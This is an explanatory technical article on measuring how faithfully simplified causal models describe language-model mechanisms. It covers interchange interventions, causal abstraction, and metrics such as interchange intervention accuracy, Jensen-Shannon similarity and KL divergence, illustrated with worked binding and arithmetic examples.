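# Faithfulness of causal models of language models: measuring how well a simplified mechanism predicts the next-token distribution

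## Causal models of a language model, and how they are tested

A causal model of a language model is a simplified account of how the network produces one of its behaviours. It consists of a few variables, with a rule for computing each from the others, and describes the network's internal workings as well as its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer neural networks, test a causal model by changing a value inside the network, making the matching change in the causal model, and comparing the two outputs. The causal model's faithfulness score is the average agreement over many such trials.

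In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed that people keep discovering new capabilities in large models, some of them harmful, years after training. They hoped that understanding the models' mechanisms would help anticipate such problems, but this only works if the account of the mechanism is right. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) warn against "just-so" stories that have no connection to the network's internal workings. They add that researchers in one sense already have every causal fact about a network, since they can inspect all its weights and activations (the numbers it computes along the way), but lack a description short enough to understand.

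### From a text to a next-token distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution.

Most current language models are transformers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a transformer first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which brings information to a token's position from that position and earlier ones, never from later ones, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that is already there. The running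 total at a position is its residual stream, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing of its own. It is a convenient place to intervene because the vector at one position after layer $\ell$ is the sum of everything the network has added there so far.

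After the last layer, the network rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, to get one number for each vocabulary token. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If a toy vocabulary has three tokens, with logits of 3 for "Ann", 1 for "Pete" and 0 for "jam", their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

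### Two causal models for one question

Given the text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", adapted from *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), a competent language model puts most of its probability on "Ann". To do so, it must keep track of who goes with what, a task researchers call binding. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2024) found through causal experiments that the activations at the positions of the people and of their attributes carry this information. This finding does not explain how the network uses the question to retrieve the right name.

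A causal model is a precise guess about this. It names a set of variables, the values each can take, and a rule that computes each variable from others. Here are two candidates, each with a single intermediate variable between the text and the answer:

- The position model stores the number of the clause that contains the queried food. Its output is the name in the clause with that number.
- The word model stores the queried food itself. Its output is the name in whichever clause contains that food.

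On the text above, the position model stores 2, the word model stores "pie", and both give "Ann". The models agree on every text of this form in which no food occurs twice, because the word and the clause number then identify the same clause, so ordinary questions about such texts cannot distinguish them.

The models make different predictions about what would happen if the stored value changed while the text stayed the same. To make such a change, called an intervention, the researcher sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. Setting the position model's variable to 1 makes it output "Pete".

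Intervening on a variable is easy in a causal model, because the researcher wrote the rules. It is harder in the network, because nobody knows in advance which vector represents "clause 1", or whether any does. The interchange intervention avoids this problem by using a vector that the network produced on another text.

### An interchange intervention, step by step

The original input is the text above. The counterfactual input, which supplies the borrowed value, is "Tom loves pie, Sue loves jam. Who loves pie?" The queried food is the same but now appears in the first clause. The procedure on the network is as follows.

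1. Run the network on the counterfactual input and save the residual stream vector at the last token after some middle layer.
2. Run the network on the original input up to the same layer, and overwrite the vector at the last token with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run and record the next-token distribution.

The swap doesn't change the vectors at any earlier position, so the later layers can still use the original text through attention. If the saved vector contains an instruction about what to fetch, the network will apply it to Pete and Ann rather than Tom and Sue.

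The same operation can be applied to both causal models. In the position model, the counterfactual input gives the variable the value 1, and the original input with the variable fixed at 1 yields "Pete". In the word model, the counterfactual input gives the variable the value "pie", and the original input with the variable fixed at "pie" still yields "Ann". If the network's probability moves to "Pete", that is evidence for the position model and against the word model.

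If the probability instead stays on "Ann", the result fits the word model, but it also fits the hypothesis that the swap did nothing, perhaps because the network has not yet processed the question at that layer. A second counterfactual input, with the same clauses but ending "Who loves jam?", distinguishes these two explanations. It gives the position model the value 2 and the word model the value "jam", which reverses their predictions.

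| What the swapped vector contains | Swap from "Who loves pie?" | Swap from "Who loves jam?" |
|---|---|---|
| The clause number (position model) | Pete | Ann |
| The queried food (word model) | Ann | Pete |
| Nothing relevant | Ann | Ann |
| The finished answer | Tom | Sue |

The counterfactual inputs use new names because of the case in the last row. Late in the network, the vector at the last token may already contain the answer, in which case swapping that vector would copy the answer too. If the counterfactual inputs had been "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam", a copied answer would have matched the word model's predictions exactly.

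Gur-Arieh and colleagues use longer lists. With four clauses, a single pair of inputs can make every candidate predict a different answer, all distinct from the answer without a swap. Two clauses contain too few names for that. They also point out that in "Ann loves pie" the name comes before the food, and attention never brings information from later positions to earlier ones, so the vector at "Ann" cannot contain "pie" for the network to match against. The word model is therefore unlikely to explain how the network answers "Who loves pie?", though it plausibly explains how it answers "What does Ann love?".

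### Alignment and causal abstraction

The test above assumed that the stored variable, if the network has one, is in the last token's vector after a particular layer. An alignment fully specifies this kind of correspondence. It matches each variable of the causal model to a part of the network's activations, and the values of those activations to values of the variable. It may leave out most of the network. Every interchange result depends on the alignment used, so a failure may mean that the causal model is wrong or only that the researcher looked in the wrong place.

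Even in a tiny network, a correct causal model can fail a swap test because its variables were matched to the wrong parts of the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that computes "A and B". It takes two inputs, 0 for false and 1 for true, rotates the pair by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four possible inputs. The obvious alignment pairs A with the first hidden value and B with the second. Suppose the original input is (0, 1), whose hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, and the researcher replaces the first hidden value with the one from (1, 1), which is 0.60. In the causal model, A and B are now both true, so the output should be "true". But the network's sum is only 1.54, so it outputs "false". If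 the researcher first rotates the hidden values back by 20 degrees and pairs A and B with the rotated coordinates, every swap comes out as the causal model predicts. The network does compute with A and B separately, but they don't correspond to individual neurons.

The causal model is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment if every permitted intervention on the network gives the same result, once translated into the causal model's terms, as the corresponding intervention on the causal model. A single mismatch means that the causal model is not a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment.

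In small cases, researchers can check exhaustively whether a network agrees with a causal model. Geiger and colleagues hand-built a network that decides whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or differ in both. The causal model has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, and swapping both variables at once, each from its own counterfactual input, gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations. They confirmed in code that the network and the causal model agree on all of them. A language model accepts any text, so researchers cannot test every combination, and the network probably does not implement the causal model perfectly. They therefore test a sample of interventions and report how closely the two agree.

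### Early work

Two groups independently introduced interchange interventions on language models in April 2020. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she"; after "The man said that", it gave "he" 13.1 times the probability of "she". To find which components were responsible, they ran the model on the nurse sentence but set single neurons or attention heads to their values from the man sentence. Relatively few components accounted for much of the effect. This method measures how much a component affects the output and requires no hypothesis about which variable the component stores.

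Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) did start from such a hypothesis in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, which gave the interchange intervention its name. Their network, a version of the language model BERT, judged whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. For example, "dance" entails "move", while "not move" entails "not dance". The proposed algorithm stores the relation between the two words and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". After preliminary trials at 36 places in the network, they chose one and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair of examples in their dataset. Within four subsets of the data, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, every swap had the predicted effect. Chance would almost never produce subsets that large, but a search algorithm selected them because they matched,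 and the largest covers less than 4% of the 2,678 examples. The paper describes the method as "not yet formally grounded".

A year later, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) provided the grounding by adopting an existing theory of when one causal system is a simplification of another. It set out the procedure that most later work follows, which is to write down a causal model, search for an alignment, and then run interchange interventions to test it. Its example is a network that adds three digits. If some location stores the sum of the first two, then running the network on (1, 2, 3) with that location's value taken from a run on (4, 5, 6) should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Probing, an older technique that trains a classifier to recover a value from activations, can show that a sum is present at a location even if nothing downstream uses it. An interchange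 intervention that changes the output as predicted is evidence that the network uses the sum.

Terminology varies between papers. Many call the original input the "base" and the counterfactual input the "source". "Activation patching" usually means an interchange intervention, but some researchers also use it for cruder changes, such as setting activations to zero.

### What "faithfulness" means here

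The word "faithfulness" comes from a wider debate about explanations of neural networks. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use it to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader, and an explanation can easily have one without the other. Faithfulness here is also separate from the faithfulness of a chain of thought, which is whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes out first. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines chain-of-thought faithfulness this way, and Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) test it step by step in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*.

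Jacovi and Goldberg also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the network loses information and must be wrong somewhere, so a counterexample is easy to find and of little use on its own. Researchers can't observe a "reasoning process" directly, so they rely on proxies for faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. For causal models, the proxy is agreement with the network under matched interventions, whether or not the network's answers are correct. If a swap makes the network output "Pete" when the correct answer is "Ann", a faithful causal model must also output "Pete".

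## What a faithfulness score measures

Causal models of real language models fall short of exact causal abstraction, and a faithfulness score measures by how much.

### Exact agreement

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write the ideal as an equation, which must hold for every input $b$ and every permitted intervention $i$:

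$$\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_i(b)\big)=\mathcal{C}_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(b)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_i(b)$ is the complete state of the network, with every activation and the output, when it runs on $b$ under the intervention $i$. $\mathcal{C}$ is the causal model. If the equation holds throughout, the causal model is an exact transformation of the network. The three Greek letters are translations:

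- $\delta$ translates the input. It turns the text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" into two clauses and a queried food.
- $\omega$ translates the intervention. Suppose the researcher overwrites the last token's vector with the one from "Tom loves pie, Sue loves jam. Who loves pie?". For the position model, this becomes "set the clause number to 1".
- $\tau$ translates the resulting state. It reads a clause number off the last token's vector and a name off the next-token distribution, and discards everything else.

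We can reach a state of the causal model either by running the network and translating the result, or by translating the input and the intervention and then running the causal model. If the position model is right, both ways lead to clause number 1 and the answer "Pete".

The alignment supplies $\tau$ and $\omega$, and $\omega$ covers only interventions that have a counterpart in the causal model. Adding random noise to a vector has no counterpart, but a vector copied from another text corresponds to the value the causal model's variable takes on that text. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues note that this rule fails if two texts produce the same vector but the causal model gives them different values, in which case causal abstraction fails under that alignment.

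### Three choices that turn the equation into a score

A single mismatch breaks the equation. Geiger and colleagues therefore define an approximate transformation, which measures how well the two sides agree:

$$\mathbb{S}_{(b,i)\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\Big(\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_i(b)\big),\ \mathcal{C}_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(b)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The researcher has to choose three things: a function $\mathrm{Sim}$ that compares two states of the causal model; a probability distribution $P$ over the inputs and interventions to test (the intervention distribution); and a statistic $\mathbb{S}$, such as the mean, that reduces all the comparisons to one number.

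They illustrate this with arithmetic. A detailed model adds two whole numbers. A simplified model works only in tens, so the translation rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 12 + 25 the detailed sum is 37, which rounds to 30, and the simplified model also gets 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 + 25 the detailed sum is 42, which rounds to 40, but the simplified model still gets 30, because it can't represent the carry from the units digits. If all units digits are equally likely, 45 of the 100 possible pairs produce a carry. Each carry costs 10, so the mean error is 4.5. Changing any of the choices changes the result, though the two models stay the same:

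| Comparison | Numbers tested | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | All units digits equally likely | Mean | 4.5 |
| Exact match (1 or 0) | All units digits equally likely | Mean | 0.55 |
| Absolute difference | All units digits equally likely | Largest value | 10 |
| Absolute difference | Units digits from 0 to 4 only | Mean | 0 |

In the last row, the simplified model looks perfect because no carry occurs. A faithfulness score means little unless the researcher also reports the three choices it depends on.

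Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave the choices open, arguing that the right metric depends on the situation. For example, someone may need an explanation to be perfectly faithful on some inputs for safety reasons, and care less about others.

### Interchange intervention accuracy and mean similarity

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the causal model give the same output. For a dataset $D$ of pairs, each with an original input $b$ and a counterfactual input $s$, it is

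$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[y_{\mathcal{N}}(b,s)=y_{\mathcal{C}}(b,s)\big].$$

The network's answer after the swap is $y_{\mathcal{N}}$, usually the most probable token, and the causal model's answer after the matching swap is $y_{\mathcal{C}}$. The bracket is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise. Here $\mathrm{Sim}$ is an exact match on the output alone, $P$ weights every pair in the dataset equally, and $\mathbb{S}$ is the mean.

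IIA doesn't measure how the network distributes the rest of its probability. If the causal model predicts "Ann", a network that gives "Ann" 0.84 and "Pete" 0.11 counts as a match, and so does one that gives them 0.40 and 0.35. Mean Jensen-Shannon similarity (JSS) captures this difference because it compares the whole next-token distributions. To use it, the causal model must supply a probability for every token, not just a best answer.

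Both scores have the form

$$F = 1-\mathbb{E}_{(b,s)\sim P}\Big[d\big(p_{\mathcal{N}}(b,s),\,p_{\mathcal{C}}(b,s)\big)\Big],$$

where $p_{\mathcal{N}}$ and $p_{\mathcal{C}}$ are the two distributions after the swap and $d$ measures their disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. If $d$ is 0 when the top tokens match and 1 when they differ, $F$ is IIA. If $d$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence in base 2, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are, $F$ is mean JSS. Geiger and colleagues also count differences in probabilities or logits as instances of approximate transformation, along with the KL divergence, an asymmetric measure of how far one distribution is from another. The KL divergence has no upper limit, so subtracting it from 1 could give a negative score, and it makes more sense to report its average directly.

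The formula alone doesn't guarantee that the score measures mechanism. If the original and counterfactual inputs are always the same text, every swap replaces a vector with itself, and IIA reduces to accuracy at predicting the network's ordinary answers. The position model and the word model would then both score perfectly on texts in which no food occurs twice. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour on inputs close to a given one, has a similar limitation. Geiger and colleagues show that its measure of fit is also an approximate transformation, with interventions on the input only. The measure gives the same result for any two networks that behave alike, however different they are inside.

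### Worst cases and distances between distributions

Earlier definitions used the largest error instead of the average. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) starts from a distance between states of the simplified model and takes its largest value over all permitted interventions and background conditions. If this value is at most $\alpha$, no prediction of the simplified model is off by more than $\alpha$. The paper's running example is a climate model that reduces maps of wind speed and sea surface temperature over the equatorial Pacific to one variable each, with El Niño as one value of the temperature variable.

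Sampling can't provide a guarantee like this for a language model, because the worst error in a sample may be smaller than the worst error overall. The mean error is much easier to estimate, but rare failures barely affect it. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, built transformers that rank the tokens in a list and paired them with an explanation that goes wrong only when the first token is the smallest. With 15 tokens, that happens in one list out of 15. The number of interventions needed to detect the fault reliably grew in proportion to the length of the list, as one would expect if only the rarity of the fault matters.

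Beckers and colleagues also propose intermediate versions. One averages over background conditions but keeps the worst intervention. Another accounts for the many detailed interventions that can correspond to a single intervention on the simplified model, weighting each by its probability. For example, setting a room to 70°F could mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but heaters with fans don't do that, so that possibility gets little or no weight. They call these weights an "intervention distribution". The term is narrower here than for $P$ above, because their score still takes the worst case over interventions on the simplified model.

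*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) measures the distance between the distributions that the two models predict over all the simplified model's variables under each intervention, and takes the largest distance. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) also takes the worst case, and measures distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

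Rischel and Weichwald's main requirement is that when someone simplifies a model in stages, the total error never exceeds the sum of the errors at each stage. The KL divergence does not meet this requirement. In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. Deleting the influence of one changes the predicted temperatures by a KL divergence of 0.22, and deleting the influence of the other changes them by a further 0.39. Yet the divergence between the original and final models is 1.52, more than twice the sum. With the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37. Rischel and Weichwald prove that this distance always meets the requirement. Mean JSS uses the divergence without the square root, so its guarantee is looser. Two steps with a JSS of 0.99 each have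 distances of 0.1, which can add up to 0.2, and squaring that gives a divergence of 0.04. The combined JSS could therefore be as low as 0.96.

The two groups also disagree about who should choose the distance. Beckers and colleagues leave it to the researcher, since one person may care whether a model predicts gender correctly and another may care only about height. Rischel and Weichwald reply that a researcher has no basis for choosing a distance without knowing what the model is for, and with that knowledge can test directly how well it does that job. Their argument seems reasonable for next-token distributions, since there is no natural distance between tokens. But the Jensen-Shannon divergence also involves a judgement, because it penalises confusing "Ann" with "Pete" as much as confusing "Ann" with "jam".

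A score based on distributions also depends on whether the researcher pools runs before comparing them. A language model produces a complete next-token distribution on every run, and mean JSS compares it with the causal model's distribution for that run. Pooling the runs first would give a weaker test. Suppose the language model outputs "Ann" on one input and "Pete" on another, while the causal model outputs "Pete" on the first and "Ann" on the second. Their pooled distributions would be identical, with each name appearing half the time, even though their outputs differ on both inputs.

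### What a comparison of outputs can miss

The equation for exact transformation compares complete states, whereas IIA and mean JSS compare only outputs. Méloux and colleagues point out that even a perfect IIA doesn't establish causal abstraction, because the intermediate variables may be wrong.

This can happen in a variant of the earlier network that adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The causal model computes $P = a + b$, then $Q = P + c$, and outputs $Q$. The network has one place aligned with $P$, which stores $a + b$, and another aligned with $Q$, which stores $a + b + c$ but computes it directly from the digits. A third place, outside the alignment, also stores $a + b$. The network outputs the value at $Q$'s place, plus the value at $P$'s place, minus the value at the third place. On an ordinary run, the values at $P$'s place and the third place cancel out, so the answer is correct.

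Let the original input again be (1, 2, 3) and the counterfactual input (4, 5, 6).

- Swapping $P$ gives 9 + 3 = 12 in the causal model and 6 + 9 − 3 = 12 in the network.
- Swapping $Q$ gives 15 in the causal model and 15 + 3 − 3 = 15 in the network.
- Swapping both gives 15 in the causal model but 15 + 9 − 3 = 21 in the network.

The same cancellation works for any digits, so IIA is perfect when each variable is tested separately. But after the first swap, $Q$ is 12 in the causal model, while the corresponding part of the network still contains 6. The causal model is wrong about how $P$ affects the answer, and we can detect this error only by inspecting $Q$ or swapping both variables at once.

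Inspecting intermediate variables is difficult in a language model. After a swap, the later activations mix information from two texts and rarely equal any vector from an ordinary run. An alignment built from interchange interventions assigns values only to vectors that some ordinary input produces, so it usually assigns none to these mixed activations. The output can always be read, so intervening on several variables together is the more practical check.

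Six small experiments by Méloux and colleagues give some evidence of how much these checks matter. Each experiment had a valid explanation and a subtly broken one, and IIA told the two apart in only two experiments. Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, succeeded in all six. It averages errors, as $F$ does, but it can intervene on several variables at once and also disturb the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Without those disturbances, it failed in two experiments. Méloux and colleagues designed the tests and the measure together, and their wider benchmark consists mostly of systems such as gases, circuits and a simulated microprocessor, with one small transformer compiled from a program. The experiments show that IIA can miss a broken explanation, but not how often it does so in trained language models.

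Comparing outputs also can't establish whether the network has computed a quantity by a given layer. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested several causal models at each of its 12 layers, with learned alignments. Each causal model had one intermediate variable, which stored a single number, the sum of two, or the sum of all three. The model that stored the full sum had a perfect IIA at every layer, even in the early layers, where results for the other models indicated that no addition had happened yet. A swap in an early layer can copy all three numbers from the counterfactual input, and later layers then add them to produce the sum that the causal model predicted. Pîslar and colleagues call this model trivial. The models that stored the sum of two numbers were more specific, but they were only partly accurate in the middle layers.

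### Circuit faithfulness and causal scrubbing

Researchers also talk about the faithfulness of a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components and connections that is supposed to be enough to produce some behaviour. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a language model should continue with "Mary". A circuit for this task specifies which attention heads and feed-forward parts the network needs, but not what they compute.

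To test a circuit, researchers ablate the rest of the network, which means replacing its activations with uninformative ones or with values from a counterfactual input. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, score the result as

$$f=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{network})-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the original input's correct answer minus the logit of the counterfactual input's correct answer, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value with everything replaced. If $m$ is 4 for the full network and 2 for the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ is −4, then $f$ is 6/8, or 0.75. $f$ can exceed 1 because the ablation may remove components that lower $m$, so a higher $f$ does not always mean a closer match to the network. Arad and colleagues evaluate circuits of nine sizes and report both the area under the curve of $f$, which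 is larger when the circuits perform well, and the area between the curve and 1, which grows with any departure from the network's behaviour.

A circuit passes if changes outside it make little difference. To pass, a causal model must correctly predict the effect of a change at the place in the network aligned with one of its variables. Geiger and colleagues can also express the circuit test as an approximate transformation, but the causal model they need has just three variables: the input, the output and a switch for whether the rest of the network is cut off. We couldn't use even a perfect circuit score to choose between the position model and the word model, since the same attention heads might implement either.

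Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, starts with a causal model. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, the method intervenes on every connection in the network. Connections the causal model treats as irrelevant receive values from random inputs, while those it treats as relevant receive values from other inputs that give the corresponding variable the same value. If the causal model is right, the network should perform as well as before. The score is the proportion of its performance that the network keeps. Researchers often report this as the loss recovered, where the loss is a penalty for giving the correct token a low probability.

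To scrub the position model in the earlier example, one could take the last token's vector from "Tom loves pie, Sue loves jam. Who loves jam?". The clause number is also 2 there, so the answer should remain "Ann". To scrub the word model, one would take the vector from the version that asks "Who loves pie?", which has the same queried food as the original. If the network actually stores the clause number, it will now answer "Pete" and its performance will drop. Replacing only this vector would not be enough, because the answer would also stay the same if the network ignored the vector. The random values elsewhere prevent this by destroying any necessary information that travels by a route the causal model omits.

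Scrubbing uses the causal model only to select inputs and never intervenes on it. It always tests the prediction that the network's behaviour will stay the same. An interchange intervention can test the prediction of a specific new answer, such as "Pete" in the original example, which neither text would produce without the swap.

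## Comparing two next-token distributions

Each trial produces two next-token distributions, one from the network and one from the causal model, and the researcher needs a measure of how far apart they are. The choice among common measures can change which of two causal models is rated closer to the network.

Suppose that after a swap, the network assigns probability 0.9 to "Ann" and 0.1 to "Pete", while the causal model assigns them 0.6 and 0.4. Both assign 0 to every other token. Below, $p$ is the network's distribution, $q$ is the causal model's, and $i$ indexes the tokens.

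### Top-token agreement and logit difference

Top-token agreement is 1 if the two distributions have the same most probable token and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_i p_i=\arg\max_i q_i\big].$$

The usual form of IIA is the average of this top-token agreement over a dataset. In the example, the agreement is 1 because both distributions give "Ann" the highest probability. It would still be 1 if the causal model gave "Ann" a probability of only 0.51, but it would fall to 0 at 0.49.

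The logit difference uses two tokens that the researcher picks in advance, $a$ and $b$:

$$\mathrm{LD}(p)=z_a-z_b=\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}.$$

The two expressions are equal because the softmax divides both tokens by the same total. The network's logit difference between "Ann" and "Pete" is ln 9, or 2.20, and the causal model's is ln 1.5, or 0.41. One way to compare the two distributions is to subtract these numbers, which gives a gap of 1.79. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) use a difference of this kind in *CausalGym* to measure the effect of an intervention. For example, they swap part of a network's activations between "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", and record how far the odds move from "is" to "are".

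Another way to compare the two distributions is to take a ratio. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the standard ratio for circuits, which is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full network's. By this measure, the causal model in the example recovers only 18% of the network's preference for "Ann", although it gets the top token right.

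A logit difference can be any real number, and it becomes infinite if one of the two tokens has zero probability. It also doesn't depend on the rest of the vocabulary, so a network that gives "Ann" 0.0009 and "Pete" 0.0001 has the same logit difference as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

### Total variation

The total variation distance adds up the differences in probability and halves the sum:

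$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|.$$

In the example, the total variation is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.30. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is symmetric, so exchanging $p$ and $q$ doesn't change it. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences* (Sason, 2015) defines it, equivalently, as the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any set of tokens. So if the total variation is 0.30, the causal model's probability for any set of tokens, such as female names, is off by at most 0.30.

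Total variation gives misplaced probability the same weight wherever it lands. Raising a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 adds as much to the distance as raising it from 0 to 0.01, even though the second change makes an impossible token possible.

### KL divergence

The KL divergence depends on ratios of probabilities:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It measures the extra surprise, in bits per token, of someone who expects tokens to follow $q$ when they really follow $p$. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The two directions generally differ:

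- From the network to the causal model, it is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.4) = 0.526 − 0.200 = 0.33 bits.
- From the causal model to the network, it is 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.1) = −0.351 + 0.800 = 0.45 bits.

The first direction, $D(p\,\|\,q)$, weights each token by the network's probability. It is large when the causal model gives almost no probability to a token that the network often produces. The second direction weights each token by the causal model's probability, so it is large when the causal model gives substantial probability to a token that the network hardly ever produces. Here the second direction is larger because the causal model gives "Pete" four times the network's probability.

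Papers usually put the system being explained first, as in $D(p\,\|\,q)$, but they don't always state the base of the logarithm. To explain a classifier, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, train a system by minimising the KL divergence between the classifier's outputs and those of a copy after the same interchange intervention. In their worked example, the classifier's probabilities for three labels are 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20, and the copy's are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. They give the divergence as 0.0361, which is correct only with base-10 logarithms. It is 0.083 with natural logarithms and 0.12 in bits.

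Some researchers convert the KL divergence into a score with a maximum of 1. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a program to find circuits, uses $1-\mathrm{KL}/\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$, where $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence after cutting every connection in the network. The score depends heavily on $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$. A divergence of 0.33 bits scores 0.90 if $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is 3.3 bits, but 0.67 if it is 1 bit.

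### Jensen-Shannon divergence and similarity

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with their average, $m=(p+q)/2$, and JSS subtracts the result from 1:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12D(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12D(q\,\|\,m),\qquad \mathrm{JSS}=1-\mathrm{JSD}.$$

In the example, $m$ is (0.75, 0.25). The KL divergence from $m$ is 0.105 bits for the network and 0.078 bits for the causal model, so the JSD is 0.091 bits and the JSS is 0.91.

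The average $m$ always gives a token at least half the probability that $p$ or $q$ gives it. The ratios inside the logarithms therefore never exceed 2, so the base-2 JSD stays between 0 and 1 even when one distribution contains zeros. Sason's version has a higher limit of 1.39 because it omits the factor of 1/2 on each KL divergence and uses natural logarithms.

The JSD is very small when two distributions differ only slightly. Suppose the network gives "Ann" 0.51 and "Pete" 0.49, and the causal model gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The top tokens differ, so top-token agreement is 0, but the JSS is 0.9997. The total variation is 0.02, and the KL divergence is about 0.001 bits in both directions. By every measure that uses the actual probabilities, this causal model is far better than the one in the first example.

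| Measure | Range | Symmetric | Effect of a zero probability | Error it punishes most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-token agreement | 0 or 1 | Yes | None | The wrong favourite |
| Gap in logit difference | 0 to infinity | Yes | Infinite if it affects a chosen token in only one distribution | Wrong odds between the two chosen tokens |
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | Yes | None | Misplaced probability, wherever it goes |
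| KL, network to causal model | 0 to infinity | No | Infinite if the causal model excludes a token the network can produce | Missing a token the network produces |
| KL, causal model to network | 0 to infinity | No | Infinite if the network excludes a token the causal model predicts | Predicting a token the network avoids |
| JSD | 0 to 1 in base 2 | Yes | Always finite | Large amounts of probability on different tokens |

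### Why a JSS of 0.95 is not 95% accuracy

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise a mean JSS of 0.95 as "95% agreement". A JSS of 0.95 corresponds to a JSD of 0.05, which means that if a fair coin flip picks one of the two distributions and one token is drawn from it, the token gives on average 0.05 bits of information about which distribution it came from. The 95% is not the share of tokens that the causal model predicts correctly.

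This leaves a lot of room for different kinds of error. Sason gives the smallest JSD that two distributions can have when their total variation is $\varepsilon$. In base 2 it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}_{\min}=1-h\Big(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\Big),\qquad h(x)=-x\log_2x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x).$$

Setting this to 0.05 gives a maximum total variation of about 0.26. The pair (0.63, 0.37) and (0.37, 0.63) nearly reaches this limit. Its JSS is 0.95, but the two distributions have different top tokens. A causal model that made this error on every run would have a mean JSS of 0.95 and an IIA of 0.

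*Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) shows that the JSD in base 2 never exceeds the total variation, so a JSS of 0.95 also requires a total variation of at least 0.05. The distributions (0.95, 0.05, 0) and (0.95, 0, 0.05) meet this bound exactly. Both give the top token a probability of 0.95, but they put the remaining 0.05 on different tokens.

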